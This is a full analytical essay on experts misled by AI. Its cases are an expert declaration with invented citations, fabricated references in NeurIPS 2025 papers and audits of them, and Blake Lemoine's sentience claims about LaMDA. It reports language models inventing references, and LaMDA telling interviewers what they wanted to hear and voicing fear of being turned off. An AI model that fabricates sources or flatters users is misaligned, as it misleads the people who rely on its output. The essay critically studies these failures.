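The lawyers also objected to one of the replacement citations. Hancock had originally cited an invented article for the claim that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos than false text. He replaced it with an editorial of his own, which, the lawyers pointed out, says that people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video. If their reading is right, the invented citation had hidden the weakness of the claim as well as the lack of a source.

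On 10 January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino excluded Hancock's declaration and did not let Ellison file a corrected one, writing that the fake citations shattered Hancock's credibility with the court. She found his explanation plausible, did not think he had cited fake sources on purpose, and did not fault him for using AI in research. But she was especially troubled that he had not checked the sworn statement's references with software, as he normally did for academic articles. That routine, rather than his knowledge of AI, may therefore have been his usual protection.

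### Invented references at an AI conference

GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text and false references, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious AI conferences. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 invented references. It gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, counted 53 in GPTZero's table, or 1.1% of the papers scanned. The true share could be higher, because the company says it found hundreds of invented references and published only 100.

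Some of the false references were obvious. One paper cited work by "Firstname Lastname and Others", another cited "John Smith and Jane Doe", and several references had identification numbers that ended in "XXXX". Any AI researcher would recognize "Firstname Lastname" as a placeholder. The researchers who submitted these papers presumably never read these entries, and at least three reviewers per paper either didn't read them or didn't object. Other references were much harder to catch, such as one that cited a real paper but left out two of its authors and added a false one.

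GPTZero profits from alarm about such errors, so it matters who checked its list. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports that a member of the company's own staff verified every reference the software had flagged. This was necessary because the software flags anything it can't find online, including real but obscure sources. Ansari classed 66 of the 100 references as wholly invented and 27 as mixtures of real and false details, but relied on GPTZero's notes to do so. One research team did confirm a mistake in its paper and supplied the correct reference.

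Ansari also suggests that a model learned one of the false references from an earlier preprint. But the preprint and the NeurIPS paper have nearly the same title and are probably two versions of the same work. If so, the authors copied the false reference from their own preprint.

Independent audits have found the same problem, though they have not verified GPTZero's list. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran software on 2.2 million references from eight AI and security conferences, examined all 2,530 suspicious ones by hand, and confirmed 739 as invalid. Between 2020 and 2025, 1.51% of NeurIPS papers had at least one invalid reference. Across the eight conferences, the share of affected papers averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

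A false reference does not prove that its author trusted an AI. The earlier figure includes years before ChatGPT existed, when people also made reference errors, as they still do. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, apparently because a website's "cite" button supplied it.

*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found far more errors than GPTZero had. It reported that roughly one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented. The count included references to works that do not exist and those with substantially wrong author lists, but not minor errors such as a wrong year. The audits used different software and definitions, so the exact share is uncertain, but GPTZero does not seem to have exaggerated it.

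The NeurIPS board told Fortune that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, the papers' content was not necessarily invalid. For example, authors might have given a model a partial description of a paper and asked it to format the reference. This could explain many of the mixtures, but it explains the references with no real counterpart less convincingly. The board also said it had told reviewers in 2025 to flag invented references. NeurIPS (2026) holds authors responsible for every reference in its handbook for the next conference, and treats invented references as a violation of its code of conduct. ACL, a conference on language processing, went further and rejected papers that contained them.

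### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In autumn 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began testing whether LaMDA, Google's conversational language model, would produce hateful or discriminatory language. He paid close attention to the chatbot and found it convincing. By June 2022 he was telling The Washington Post that LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences of its own.

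Lemoine's reasons came mainly from his conversations with LaMDA. Its replies described emotions, claimed that it was a person and expressed a deep fear of being turned off. They also changed his mind about one of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which he took as a sign of real thought. He argued that whether a mind counts as a person should not depend on whether it is made of brain tissue or code. He told the newspaper that he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist, and had then tried to support it with experiments.

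Google replied that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and a lot of evidence that it wasn't. Its spokesman said such systems imitate the exchanges in millions of sentences and can talk about any fantastical topic. The company put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, then dismissed him in July 2022. It called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies.

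Whether a machine could be sentient is a philosophical question that neither side could settle by experiment. Some philosophers think the right kind of information processing would be enough for experience, while others think experience requires a living body. Google's point about imitation explains how LaMDA could describe fear without feeling any, but it doesn't prove that LaMDA felt nothing.

What a chatbot's own testimony is worth is a separate question, and an easier one. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the testimony on the odds that the chatbot is sentient:

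new odds = old odds × P(claims sentience, if sentient) / P(claims sentience, if not sentient)

A model trained on human writing has seen countless descriptions of feelings, so it may well produce similar ones whether or not it has any feelings. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a chatbot is sentient. If the chatbot would claim sentience 95% of the time if it were sentient and 90% of the time if it weren't, hearing the claim should raise that estimate only to about 1.05%. A moving conversation can therefore be almost worthless as evidence of sentience, even if the chatbot is sentient.

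Lemoine's own transcript contains reasons to discount what LaMDA told him. He opened by asking whether he was right to assume that it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and LaMDA agreed. It later listed time with friends and family among its pleasures, though it had no family. When Lemoine asked about its descriptions of things it could not have done, such as being in a classroom, LaMDA answered that it was trying to empathise, and he carried on with the interview.

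When Washington Post reporter Nitasha Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine's explanation was that she had never treated it like a person, so it had told her what she wanted to hear. If that is right, the same explanation applies to LaMDA's claim to Lemoine that it was a person. The denial is then no better as evidence than the claim, particularly since developers can train a chatbot to give either answer.

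Lemoine's case differs from a radiologist's wrong reading of a mammogram because there is no established way to check whether a system is sentient. Whether or not he was right about LaMDA, he treated its words as far stronger evidence than they were, even though he had worked on AI for years and knew in general how such models learn.

### What the incidents leave open

A single clear case shows that people who understand AI can be misled by it. Collecting more cases cannot show whether this happens to specialists more or less often than to other people.

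Well-known incidents are a biased sample because journalists choose which ones to report. They are more likely to report on two invented references when a misinformation expert submits them to a court than when a student includes them in an essay. Judge Laura Provinzino remarked on the irony of the expert's mistake. Specialists will therefore be overrepresented among famous cases even if they are unusually careful.

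The famous cases also leave out everyone who used the same tools without trouble. Nobody knows how many expert witnesses have drafted declarations with GPT-4o and checked every reference. Google did give a rough figure for LaMDA, telling The New York Times that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to the model and reached a different conclusion from Lemoine's. That suggests his reaction was rare among specialists, although colleagues who half agreed with him had good reason to keep quiet. No group of lay people had the same conversations, so the specialists' reactions can't be compared with theirs.

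The NeurIPS scan does give a rate, but not for individual people. A paper may have ten authors, and readers can't tell from its reference list whether a professor or a first-year student added the false entry. The scan also included no comparable papers from outside AI.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing AI specialists with other researchers. It audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, treating the rate of untraceable references before language models as normal error and counting only the increase since then as invented. By 2025, invented references were markedly more common in computer science and the social sciences than in other fields. This does not necessarily show that knowing about computers makes people more careless with AI.

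However, fields whose authors used more AI in their writing also had more invented references (r = .44). Computer scientists may have had more chances to make the mistake, just as knowledgeable investors may be defrauded more often because they hear more pitches. Computer scientists could have a higher overall error rate even if they were more careful each time they used a chatbot.

Zhao and colleagues also found that less experienced authors were more likely to cite papers that don't exist. On arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication, senior authors whose papers contained invented references had published 62% less before 2023 than senior authors on similar papers. People who know a literature well may recognise a title that doesn't belong in it. But newer researchers may also use AI more, so this is only weak evidence that domain expertise protects people.

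### Being persuaded and failing to check

Of the three cases, only Lemoine's clearly involved persuasion by an AI. He had months to think, read LaMDA's answers closely and changed his beliefs because of them. Hancock already believed the claims that the invented articles supported, and still stood by them afterwards, so GPT-4o did not persuade him of anything. Most of the NeurIPS authors were probably not persuaded either, and seem to have accepted formatted citations without looking them up.

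Researchers often don't check references even though they know some may be invented. Of the 94 people who gave valid answers to a survey by Xu and colleagues, 77% called invented references a major problem or a critical crisis, but 41% admitted to pasting in formatted references without checking them. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 77% did not check references thoroughly and 80% had never suspected a fake one.

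Time pressure is a likely reason for the lack of checking. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 12,343 two years earlier. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530 suspicious references by hand. But the survey did not test whether busier people checked less, and Hancock publicly blamed a lost reminder rather than a deadline.

Software can catch many of these errors regardless of what the author knows about AI. Russinovich and colleagues checked one conference's papers for about four cents each. Such software would not have helped Lemoine, because no database can show whether a chatbot is afraid. It also doesn't detect when a real article is cited for a claim it doesn't contain. Zhao and colleagues consider this problem more common than an invented title and harder to find. Someone has to read and understand the article to catch this error.
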